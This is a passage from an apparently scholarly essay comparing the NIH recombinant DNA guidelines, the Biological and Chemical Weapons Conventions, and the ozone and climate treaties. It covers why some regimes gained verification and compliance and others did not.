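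The Asilomar organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. They expected it to cause alarm and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). But the Convention did not take effect until 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). Three Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was planning secret weapons work with the same genetic engineering techniques.

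The meeting also excluded genetic intervention in humans and dealt with "the means, not the ends", according to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food. The participants ignored an appeal for support from Alexander Goldfarb, a Soviet molecular biologist who wanted to emigrate. Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against biological weapons for years, was not there. Cobb thinks he would have given the others a better understanding of the weapons threat.

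The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Biologists knew how to make laboratories safer, but they could not find out what foreign armies were doing. When scientists met again for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, the organisers did include biological weapons, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports.

### How the recommendations became rules

The recommendations went to a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. In July 1976 the NIH, under its director Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level on two scales.

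Physical containment ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and depended on how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain that seldom settles in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain genetically until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive. EK3 used the same kind of strain as EK2, but researchers also had to test its safety by feeding it to animals.

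The two scales worked together, so a dangerous microbe would have to escape the room and then survive outside it. The NIH could also change the guidelines as evidence came in. Within a few years, researchers found the dangers were much smaller than many had feared, and the NIH relaxed some of the rules. It has since tightened others and extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA.

### Why a funder could do the work of a treaty

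Members of Congress introduced several bills to control the research, but none passed. The guidelines never became a treaty either. They worked mainly because the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold funding from institutions that broke them. Biologists were also used to guidance from NIH committees, so the rules did not seem imposed from outside.

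The type of danger mattered at least as much. The scientists at Asilomar were worried about accidents, and a leak would have harmed the laboratory's own staff first. A researcher might still have cut corners to publish before a rival, but would have gained little compared with the loss of a grant. States in an arms race are much more tempted to cheat, because a secret weapon may be worth more to them than anything the other side can withhold.

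Governments also did not have to negotiate with one another, because an American laboratory gained little by being careless if a French one was. Each country could write its own rules, and many borrowed from the same source. Berg's account for the Nobel Prize website says that comparable bodies in other countries issued guidelines after Asilomar. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how, in Western Europe, the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, set up an advisory committee to work on them.

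The NIH had less power over private companies without NIH grants, because it had no funding to withdraw. Imperiale and Casadevall report that such companies have nevertheless complied voluntarily. The agency had no power over a secret military laboratory, whose funder wants the weapon. The approach that worked for laboratory accidents therefore could not prevent deliberate misuse by a state, a problem the organisers at Asilomar had left to the diplomats.

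### Britain separates germs from gas

States promised in the 1925 Geneva Protocol not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. Many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the Protocol did not ban making or storing these weapons.

Pugwash scientists held a conference on biological weapons in 1959. In the 1960s a Pugwash study group arranged trial visits to microbiological laboratories in a few European countries to see what an inspector could learn there. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later took over much of this work. In 1969 a group of experts appointed by the United Nations secretary-general published a report on the weapons' likely effects. These groups gave diplomats a common description of the danger.

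In August 1968 Britain made a treaty possible by proposing to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Armies had used gas on a large scale and still held big stocks, so they would not give it up without serious inspections, and negotiators were far from agreeing on those. Few generals relied on biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. Britain thought that nobody could reliably verify a ban on them, but that a ban was worth having anyway. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected that a separate treaty would reduce the pressure on governments to ban chemical weapons.

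On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Meselson had argued for this in papers for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. But the administration had also done its own review, and several of the president's advisers doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed biological ones too. Cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries. Both the experts' advice and American interests favored giving them up, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

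The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971. It and the United States submitted identical drafts that August, and states began signing the Convention in April 1972, less than four years after the British proposal.

### A broad ban without inspectors

The Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report on the Geneva meetings by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that the criterion covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so new science does not make the ban obsolete.

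The criterion also makes violations hard to prove. Two laboratories may hold the same anthrax, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a bomb. An inspector would have to judge what the staff intend to do with it, and the Convention provides no inspectors. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

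Guthrie nevertheless credits the Convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people had feared. Imperiale and Casadevall add that there is no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. It is difficult to tell how much the Convention contributed to either outcome. Britain could propose such a weak treaty because most armies did not want the weapons. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about shallow promises applies to those armies, but not to the Soviet army.

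### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and expanded its programme greatly after signing the Convention. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade Leonid Brezhnev that the new genetics had military uses. In 1973 the leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make drugs and vaccines while much of its staff worked on weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme.

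This complicates Evangelista's argument about closed states. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who may have taken the case against missile defences to the Soviet leaders, was also a vice-president of the Academy. Access to the leadership helped a scientist who wanted weapons as much as one who wanted restraint.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and gave the same explanation to American scientists. Meselson, one of the best-informed Americans on the subject, thought it plausible. After the Soviet Union broke up, he led a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. So an unofficial exchange between respected scientists had brought a false explanation to the West.

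Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mostly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that same year that the programme had existed.

Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Alibek, quoted by Founders Pledge, recalled that Soviet intelligence had found no concrete evidence of American weapons work, but that people inside the Soviet programme believed "there could be no doubt that such work continued." Defensive research at Fort Detrick, the old centre of the American programme, seemed to confirm their belief. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts, including proof of defensive intent, might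 have prevented the Soviet build-up.

This testimony calls for caution because Alibek published it years later, when he was working on biodefence in the United States, and fear of the Americans is a more sympathetic motive than ambition. Managers of a secret programme also had an interest in believing that the enemy had one. Even if he described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, he could not infer from them why Brezhnev approved the programme.

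The quotation weakens the case for expert contacts. If Soviet officials believed in an American programme despite a lack of evidence, reassurance from visiting American professors might not have changed their minds either. Alibek said he changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991, but he was on an official delegation that saw the buildings during an exchange of visits the governments had arranged. His account is some evidence that openness can correct a false belief, but probably not that a conference could have done so.

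### VEREX and the failed protocol

The parties to the Convention tried to repair it in stages. In 1986 they agreed to send each other yearly information about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Participation was poor for a long time but has improved. By December 2025 the parties had submitted 117 returns for that year, a record for the sixth year running (CBW Events, 2025). That is only about three in five of the 189 parties (Prior, 2026), and nobody verifies the information they send.

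In 1991 the parties set up a group of government experts, nicknamed VEREX, to study only the scientific and technical aspects of verification. The group met between March 1992 and September 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, interviews and on-site sampling. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying.

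An example shows why they did not promise more. Suppose that 1,000 facilities could make biological weapons and five secretly do. Inspectors visit all of them, notice something suspicious at 80 percent of the guilty sites, and wrongly suspect 5 percent of the innocent ones. They would suspect four violators but also about 50 innocent facilities, so only about 7 percent of their suspicions would be correct. More information about each site would make their suspicions more accurate, but it would also expose more commercial and military secrets.

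Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 under Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who had chaired VEREX. By spring 2001 he had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept some routine visits, and admit investigators if another party made a serious accusation. A new organisation would have run the system.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting would save it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater, but would reveal trade secrets and details of American defences against biological attack. Drug companies had lobbied hard against random visits, since a company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe that an inspector could carry off on a swab. The government had secrets too, and that September newspapers revealed that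 its biodefence researchers had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it worked. A foreign inspector might have taken this for a violation.

Many other governments, including most of America's European allies, were willing to accept Tóth's text. Export controls on biological equipment were another obstacle, since several states wanted the protocol to loosen them and the exporting countries opposed this. But the American decision ended the talks. At a conference of the parties that December, the United States proposed cancelling the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year without a result.

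The American arguments have some merit, because a clean report could give false reassurance if a visit would miss most violations. But the protocol's supporters hoped that declarations and visits together would make a large programme such as Biopreparat harder to hide, and they had not claimed that the protocol would catch everyone.

### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the formal agenda until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven subjects, including scientific advances, compliance and verification, and help for poorer countries. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block its report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group ran out of time in December 2025. The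 group met twice more in 2026.

In February 2026 the delegates agreed that a new body should take up compliance and verification after the next review conference, in 2027, but not on what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to the bans on acquiring biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many others wanted to cover more of the Convention. The delegates also argued about whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures", wording that the parties had accepted in 2022.

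By the end of the August session, the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, but they were further from success than this figure suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how delegates began the session by rejecting paragraphs in the formal meeting that they had accepted in private consultations. Every agreed paragraph also remains provisional until the whole report is ready. The unsettled subjects included export controls, which had divided the parties for decades, and the role of consensus in the new bodies. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States was sometimes alone in opposing a compromise.

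Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The delegates left the remaining disputes to the group's last session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Some were already wondering privately whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

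Even complete success would give the Convention a body to advise on new science, another to organise assistance, and further talks on verification, but no inspectors. The science may advance faster than those talks. The group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He also warned that if the report only started another process, some measures might not take effect until after the 2032 review conference.

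### Chemical weapons and the inspectors in The Hague

When negotiators separated biological from chemical weapons, they promised in the Biological Weapons Convention to keep working on a chemical ban. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention about twenty years later, in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, employs the inspectors. States must declare their stocks and their relevant factories. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, under stricter rules for the chemicals closest to weapons. Any party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

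This system has not prevented every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other parties suspended some of Syria's rights, acting on findings of a kind that nobody could have provided after Sverdlovsk.

| | NIH guidelines | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
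|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Accidents | A secret state programme | Large military stocks and secret production |
| Who checks | Institutions and their funder | Nobody | A standing inspectorate |
| Expert work on checking before adoption | About two years, on laboratory safety | A few trial visits | About twenty years |
| Industry's part | Voluntary compliance | Little in 1972; drug companies opposed visits in the 1990s | Chemical companies helped to design the inspections |
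| What a violator risks | Loss of grants | A complaint to the Security Council | Inspection, suspension of rights, referral to the United Nations |

Chemical weapons are easier to check than biological ones, mostly because an army has to make and store tonnes of them. Production also uses particular ingredients and leaves traces that chemists can identify. If bacteria doubled every hour and never ran out of food, a thousandth of a gram would become almost 17 kilograms in a day. A state can therefore keep a small culture instead of a stockpile, and destroy it before inspectors arrive.

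The chemical companies also behaved differently from the drug companies. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they feared that diplomats would write unworkable rules without their help. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. Industry representatives met government officials at a large conference in Canberra in 1989, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. This let them design procedures to protect trade secrets before the procedures became law. In 1997 the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

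Experts also spent longer preparing. In the early 1970s, Finnish chemists began developing methods to detect traces of chemical weapons. In 1974, Pugwash started a series of workshops on chemical weapons that brought together scientists and diplomats from East and West. By the time governments wanted a treaty, they could draw on tested methods and people who had known each other for years.

Preparation alone could not have produced the chemical weapons treaty. The formal talks made slow progress for most of the 1980s and sped up only after Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in 1987 and the Cold War ended. The biological protocol failed despite nearly ten years of work, counting VEREX. With so few cases, we cannot separate the effects of easier checking from those of a cooperative industry, particularly because easier checking probably helped make companies cooperative. Companies are more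 willing to admit inspectors who are looking for a known chemical than inspectors who might want to sample everything in the building.

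## Climate change and the ozone layer

The ozone and climate treaties both go back to meetings in Austria in 1985. In March, governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in Vienna. In October, scientists at a conference in Villach warned of unprecedented warming and suggested that a task force consider a climate convention. Every country has since joined the ozone treaties, and their parties have phased out nearly all the chemicals they first set out to control. The climate treaties contain few binding duties to cut emissions. In 2026 the United States left one of them and gave notice that it would leave another.

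### Ozone talks before there was proof

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. Other researchers had just suggested that chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. If both theories were right, CFCs would eventually cause more skin cancer by letting more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

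The United States and some Nordic countries soon banned CFCs in most aerosols. The European Community also cut aerosol use, but it relied mainly on capping its companies' capacity to make CFCs, and its production was still below the cap. By 1985 each side wanted everyone else to adopt the measure it had already taken. The Vienna Convention therefore required its parties only to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", which it did not define.

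The evidence was also still thin. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005 testimony to the US Senate by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, concedes that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s, but existing models could not explain this "ozone hole", and most scientists thought it might have a natural cause.

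### The workshops of 1986

To prepare for new talks, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held workshops in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) lists experts from 26 countries at Leesburg, along with several trade associations. American environmentalists presented papers, and journalists could attend the first three days. Benedick told the participants that they had come to exchange views, not to negotiate. Governments had sent many of them, so the meeting was closer to track 1.5 than to track two.

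The Leesburg meeting gave both sides a reason to drop their preferred plans. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American environmental research group, had modelled how much chlorine would be in the atmosphere by 2075. Without controls, he expected about 14 parts per billion. Limits on particular uses, such as aerosols, lowered this only to between 12 and 14, because manufacturers could sell the gases for other uses. Capping production at existing capacity lowered it to about 11, and holding production at its 1984 level lowered it to 7. Scientists later found that the Antarctic ozone losses had begun at about 2 parts per billion.

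The participants also worked on how to measure a country's share. Ingrid Kökeritz proposed counting what a country produced and imported, minus what it exported, and someone suggested calling this "consumption". According to the notes to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the State Department's position papers for the coming negotiations used the same formula, except that they also subtracted any CFCs a country destroyed. The Montreal Protocol now contains a version of it. In October, UNEP reissued the workshop report as a background paper for the official negotiators.

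This is better evidence of a transfer of ideas than the Pugwash cases offer, because the documents survive and the dates are close together. American officials may still have thought of the formula themselves. Any transfer would also have been easy, because Benedick chaired the workshop and then led the American delegation.

The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits Leesburg with helping to persuade sceptical companies. That same month, a coalition of about 500 American CFC producers and users accepted the idea of international controls. Its members also had a commercial motive, since Congress might otherwise have restricted them but not their European competitors.

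Formal negotiations opened in December 1986. Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position, and Benedick recalls them arguing that people could simply wear hats and sunglasses. President Reagan decided against them, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989.

### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The Protocol of 1987 was fairly modest. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their consumption of three related chemicals, the halons. Developing countries could wait another ten years. CFCs last so long that these cuts could not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A paper at Leesburg estimated that 56 percent of the CFC-11 released in 1987 would still be in the air in 2030, and that countries would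 have to cut emissions by 85 percent just to keep concentrations steady.

Four features of the treaty helped governments to tighten it and to bring in the countries that had stayed out.

**Trade limits.** Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the Protocol, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. At Leesburg, the experts had argued over goods made with CFCs that no longer contain any, such as computer chips. The parties eventually decided they could not police those.

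The parties can use a procedure called adjustment to speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list, without ratifying anything. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it also meets conditions on which countries it includes. The change then binds even the countries that voted against it. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a government that objects knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties used adjustment to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

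The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel deals with technology and has included engineers from companies that used CFCs. These engineers could tell negotiators which uses of CFCs already had substitutes, something few atmospheric scientists would have known.

An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. Neither India nor China joined the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund that pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A committee with equal numbers of seats for donors and recipients oversees it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

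A simple model illustrates how the trade limits and the fund work together. Suppose that joining costs a country c and that its own cuts bring it a benefit b. If it stays out, each member's refusal to trade costs it t. If it joins, the fund pays it f. The country enjoys the benefit of other countries' cuts either way. With n members already inside, it gains by joining when

$$b + tn \ge c - f$$

If b = 1, c = 3 and t = 0.5, and there is no fund, the country joins once there are four members. With a grant of 1, it joins once there are two. Without the trade limits, it would stay out even with the grant, however many others had joined. The model assumes that members would cut off trade even though doing so also costs them something. The Protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption, so being excluded from trade with them was costly from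 the start.

### Villach and an advisory group without money

The scientists who met at Villach in October 1985 came mostly from developed countries. They attended in a personal capacity, although UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions sponsored the conference. They agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history, and said that scientists and policymakers should begin working together on possible responses. In *The Development of an International Agenda*, Franz attributes their new sense of urgency partly to a few "entrepreneurs" who pressed for action.

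UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just overseen the Vienna Convention and wanted a similar agreement on climate. In 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two members from each. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, explains that the group achieved so little because it had no budget, no clear list of subjects and no duty to report to governments. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group, said it had "no money and no muscle", and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

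One member raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, and most of the group had little control over them. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science behind such a general threshold was weak, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable was a value judgment that scientists were not qualified to make.

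In June 1988 a much larger conference met in Toronto. In its final declaration, the conference called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent from 1988 levels by 2005, a figure that came from a small group of energy experts. The declaration was not binding, and no treaty included the target. World emissions rose by roughly a third between 1988 and 2005.

### Why Washington wanted a panel of governments

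Agrawala shows that the proposal for an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) predates these meetings, although participants have credited them with the panel's creation. American agencies were discussing an intergovernmental body in 1986, and the WMO's executive council asked for one in June 1987, before either workshop and a year before the Toronto conference. The panel first met in November 1988. Michael Oppenheimer, who attended the 1987 workshops and the Toronto conference, wrote that the workshops provided a basis for Toronto, which gave impetus to the panel.

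He traces the decision to a letter that Tolba sent to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. The agencies that discussed the letter disagreed:

- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The department also had a rival assessment of its own, which it had tried without much success to promote at Villach.
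- The White House thought the science inconclusive and did not want expensive policies.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in settling the scientific disputes first.

An intergovernmental assessment gave each of them something, because it would involve official experts, postpone any action, and make a convention easier to reach later. American officials had another reason to want a joint body, which was to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy. The United States never formally submitted a proposal, but the WMO had followed the American discussions closely and circulated a similar plan to its members in March 1988.

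Benedick remembers the origin somewhat differently. He testified that he recommended an international assessment body in the summer of 1987, which is too late for him to have started the process. He also recalled that some officials who usually opposed environmental rules supported the idea because they expected governments to gain more control over the science, while environmental groups feared the same thing. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin also considers control a likely American motive and notes that the United States chaired the working group on policy responses.

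There were also better reasons for the design. Bolin, who became the panel's first chairman, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and officials. Because government representatives approve the panel's summaries word by word, it could have ended up saying only what governments wanted. Agrawala suggests that it kept its scientific standing partly because the governments and agencies behind it wanted different things, so none of them could control it. The respected scientists who had already joined then attracted others.

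Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations on the climate convention, said that governments would "definitely not" have signed it without the IPCC. He thought taking part in the IPCC had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala treats Ripert as a fairly neutral witness because he was not a scientist, but Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee and Agrawala had worked for the panel.

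Tolba meanwhile tried to repeat the ozone method with a small task force of legal and technical experts that would draft a climate convention away from the politics of the General Assembly. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the task force, partly because developing countries had played little part in the IPCC's first assessment. Both countries also considered climate a question of economic development. In 1990 the General Assembly took over the negotiations.

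### From Rio to Paris

Governments signed the climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and have since tried three ways of adding to it.

| Step | Legally binding | Not legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Report emissions, adopt national programmes, and, for the richest countries, provide money | The aim that industrialised countries return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 |
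| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Numerical limits for the industrialised countries that ratified | Developing countries had no limits at all |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Nothing new | National pledges, a 2°C goal, and a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Submit a new national target every five years, pursue policies meant to achieve it, and report on progress | Actually achieving the target |

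The Kyoto Protocol came closest to the Montreal model. It required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would limit American emissions without committing developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. To take effect, the Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions, so the American refusal gave Russia a veto. The Protocol did not take effect until February 2005.

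Canada withdrew in 2012, when it was far from meeting its target. The countries that stayed met their targets, but some did so by buying credits, and emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe were well below their limits because Soviet-era industry had collapsed. This record fits well with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about high compliance with shallow promises.

At Copenhagen, a group of leaders wrote a short political accord in the last hours of the conference. Several countries objected, so the full conference only "took note" of it. Most large emitters still made pledges under it, including China and the United States, which had no limits under Kyoto.

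The Paris Agreement put that approach into a treaty. Each government sets its own target, and the binding duties are mostly about procedure. Hours before the conference adopted the text, American lawyers noticed that a sentence on rich countries' targets used "shall" where they had expected "should", and the organisers changed it as a technical correction. With "shall", President Obama would probably have needed the Senate's consent. He instead joined by executive agreement, which made it easier for his successor to leave.

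### The American withdrawals

The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Schonhardt (2026) reports in *So long, Paris* that this made the United States the only country to have left twice.

On 7 January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention, according to World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). On 27 February the government notified the United Nations that it was withdrawing from the convention. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027, as the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026)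 confirms.

No other country had followed by November 2026. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, presented this as a sign of strength in Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo* (2026). But the 2026 conference in Antalya ended without an agreement after European and vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls it the first such failure since Copenhagen. The United States sent no delegation for the second year in a row.

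Democratic politicians who travelled to Antalya promised that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement under a future president. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* notes that they may struggle to convince other governments that another return would last. Returning will also be harder than in 2021, because only parties to the UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so the United States would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin it based on that vote.

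The climate treaties have done some good. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* reports that, according to the rejected text, the world would warm by a little over 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their current plans, compared with projections of more than 4°C before Paris. Some of this improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which result more from national subsidies and Chinese manufacturing than from any treaty.

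### Did the experts make the difference?

Peter Haas, who developed the theory of epistemic communities, considers the protection of the ozone layer a success for such a community. Drawing on more than 35 interviews and on documents from UNEP and the State Department, he found that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials supplied information to governments and manufacturers, helped them write policies, and sometimes took over decision-making channels. He thinks the community's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the choices facing everyone else.

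Benedick also says the negotiators could not have reached agreement without a shared body of scientific data, such as the three-volume assessment of the ozone layer that about 150 scientists from several countries produced in the mid-1980s. He had an obvious interest in presenting his treaty as a triumph of reason, but his account includes facts that complicate that picture, such as how speculative the science still was.

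In her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*, Karen Litfin questioned how far the experts had agreed. She argued that the available knowledge did not point to a single policy, and that intermediaries, many of them in the Environmental Protection Agency, framed it in ways that favoured strict controls. She also thought the ozone hole influenced the talks, although the negotiators had formally set it aside. At Leesburg, the NASA scientist Robert Watson asked participants not to let the hole affect their approach until researchers had had a year or two to study it, but it seems unlikely that everyone managed this.

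Climate is a bigger problem for Haas. Agrawala thinks that when governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone in 1985, the scientific case on climate was probably at least as strong as the case on ozone. The IPCC later gave climate scientists a larger, more official platform than the ozone experts had in the 1980s. If expert consensus were enough, governments should have agreed on strict climate rules by the 1990s. Agrawala concludes that the result may depend more on powerful governments and the lobbies opposing an agreement than on the quality of the assessments.

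The experts were still necessary, because without Molina and Rowland nobody would have had a reason to restrict CFCs.

### Costs, producers and treaty design

For the United States, the estimated benefits of cutting CFCs far exceeded the costs. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, compared official and academic estimates for the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had put the American cost of the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion and the benefit at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefit would have been well over $1 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, one prominent model put the American cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. These figures depend heavily on how economists value deaths and damage many decades away, but the difference between the two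 treaties is so large that it would probably remain under quite different assumptions.

One weakness of the cost argument is that nobody had cheap substitutes for most uses in 1987. Benedick says the Protocol's targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that companies developed alternatives because the treaty assured them of a market. AT&T, for example, helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit for cleaning circuit boards. So the low cost was partly a result of the treaty. However, DuPont had said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation made them profitable, and no oil company could have said anything similar about its main product.

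An agreement was also easier to carry out because only a few companies made CFCs. A paper at Leesburg pointed out that this would simplify monitoring. The same chemical companies could also make and sell the replacements, whereas a coal mine cannot switch to making solar panels. But having few producers did not make their governments want an agreement, and even a small industry can be very influential. Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

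Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, put more weight on treaty design in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argued that the Montreal Protocol's trade limits removed the advantage of staying out, and that Kyoto had nothing comparable. Kyoto also had no quick way to adjust its targets. Its parties agreed on a second round in 2012, but these targets needed ratification and did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

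Climate negotiators could not simply have copied the ozone rules, though. Almost every product takes energy to make, so a ban on trade with outsiders would have covered most of world trade, and the difficulty with computer chips at Leesburg would have arisen for nearly everything. In the model above, if joining costs 10 instead of 3, a country would join only once there were 18 members or if it received a much larger grant. Governments could also let a majority tighten the CFC timetable because the stakes were modest, but few would give other countries that power over their energy supply.

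These explanations are hard to separate, because nearly all of them favored ozone and there are only two cases. Cost seems to best explain why governments accepted binding cuts on CFCs but not on carbon dioxide. The Protocol's design then helped them go much further than they had agreed to in 1987.

The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs shows the experts' influence most clearly. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators that the company stop production, saying that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for the hole over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The company was already working on substitutes, so it had less to lose than it would have a few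 years earlier, but its costs had not changed in those three weeks.

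## Statistical studies of mediation, treaties and international organisations

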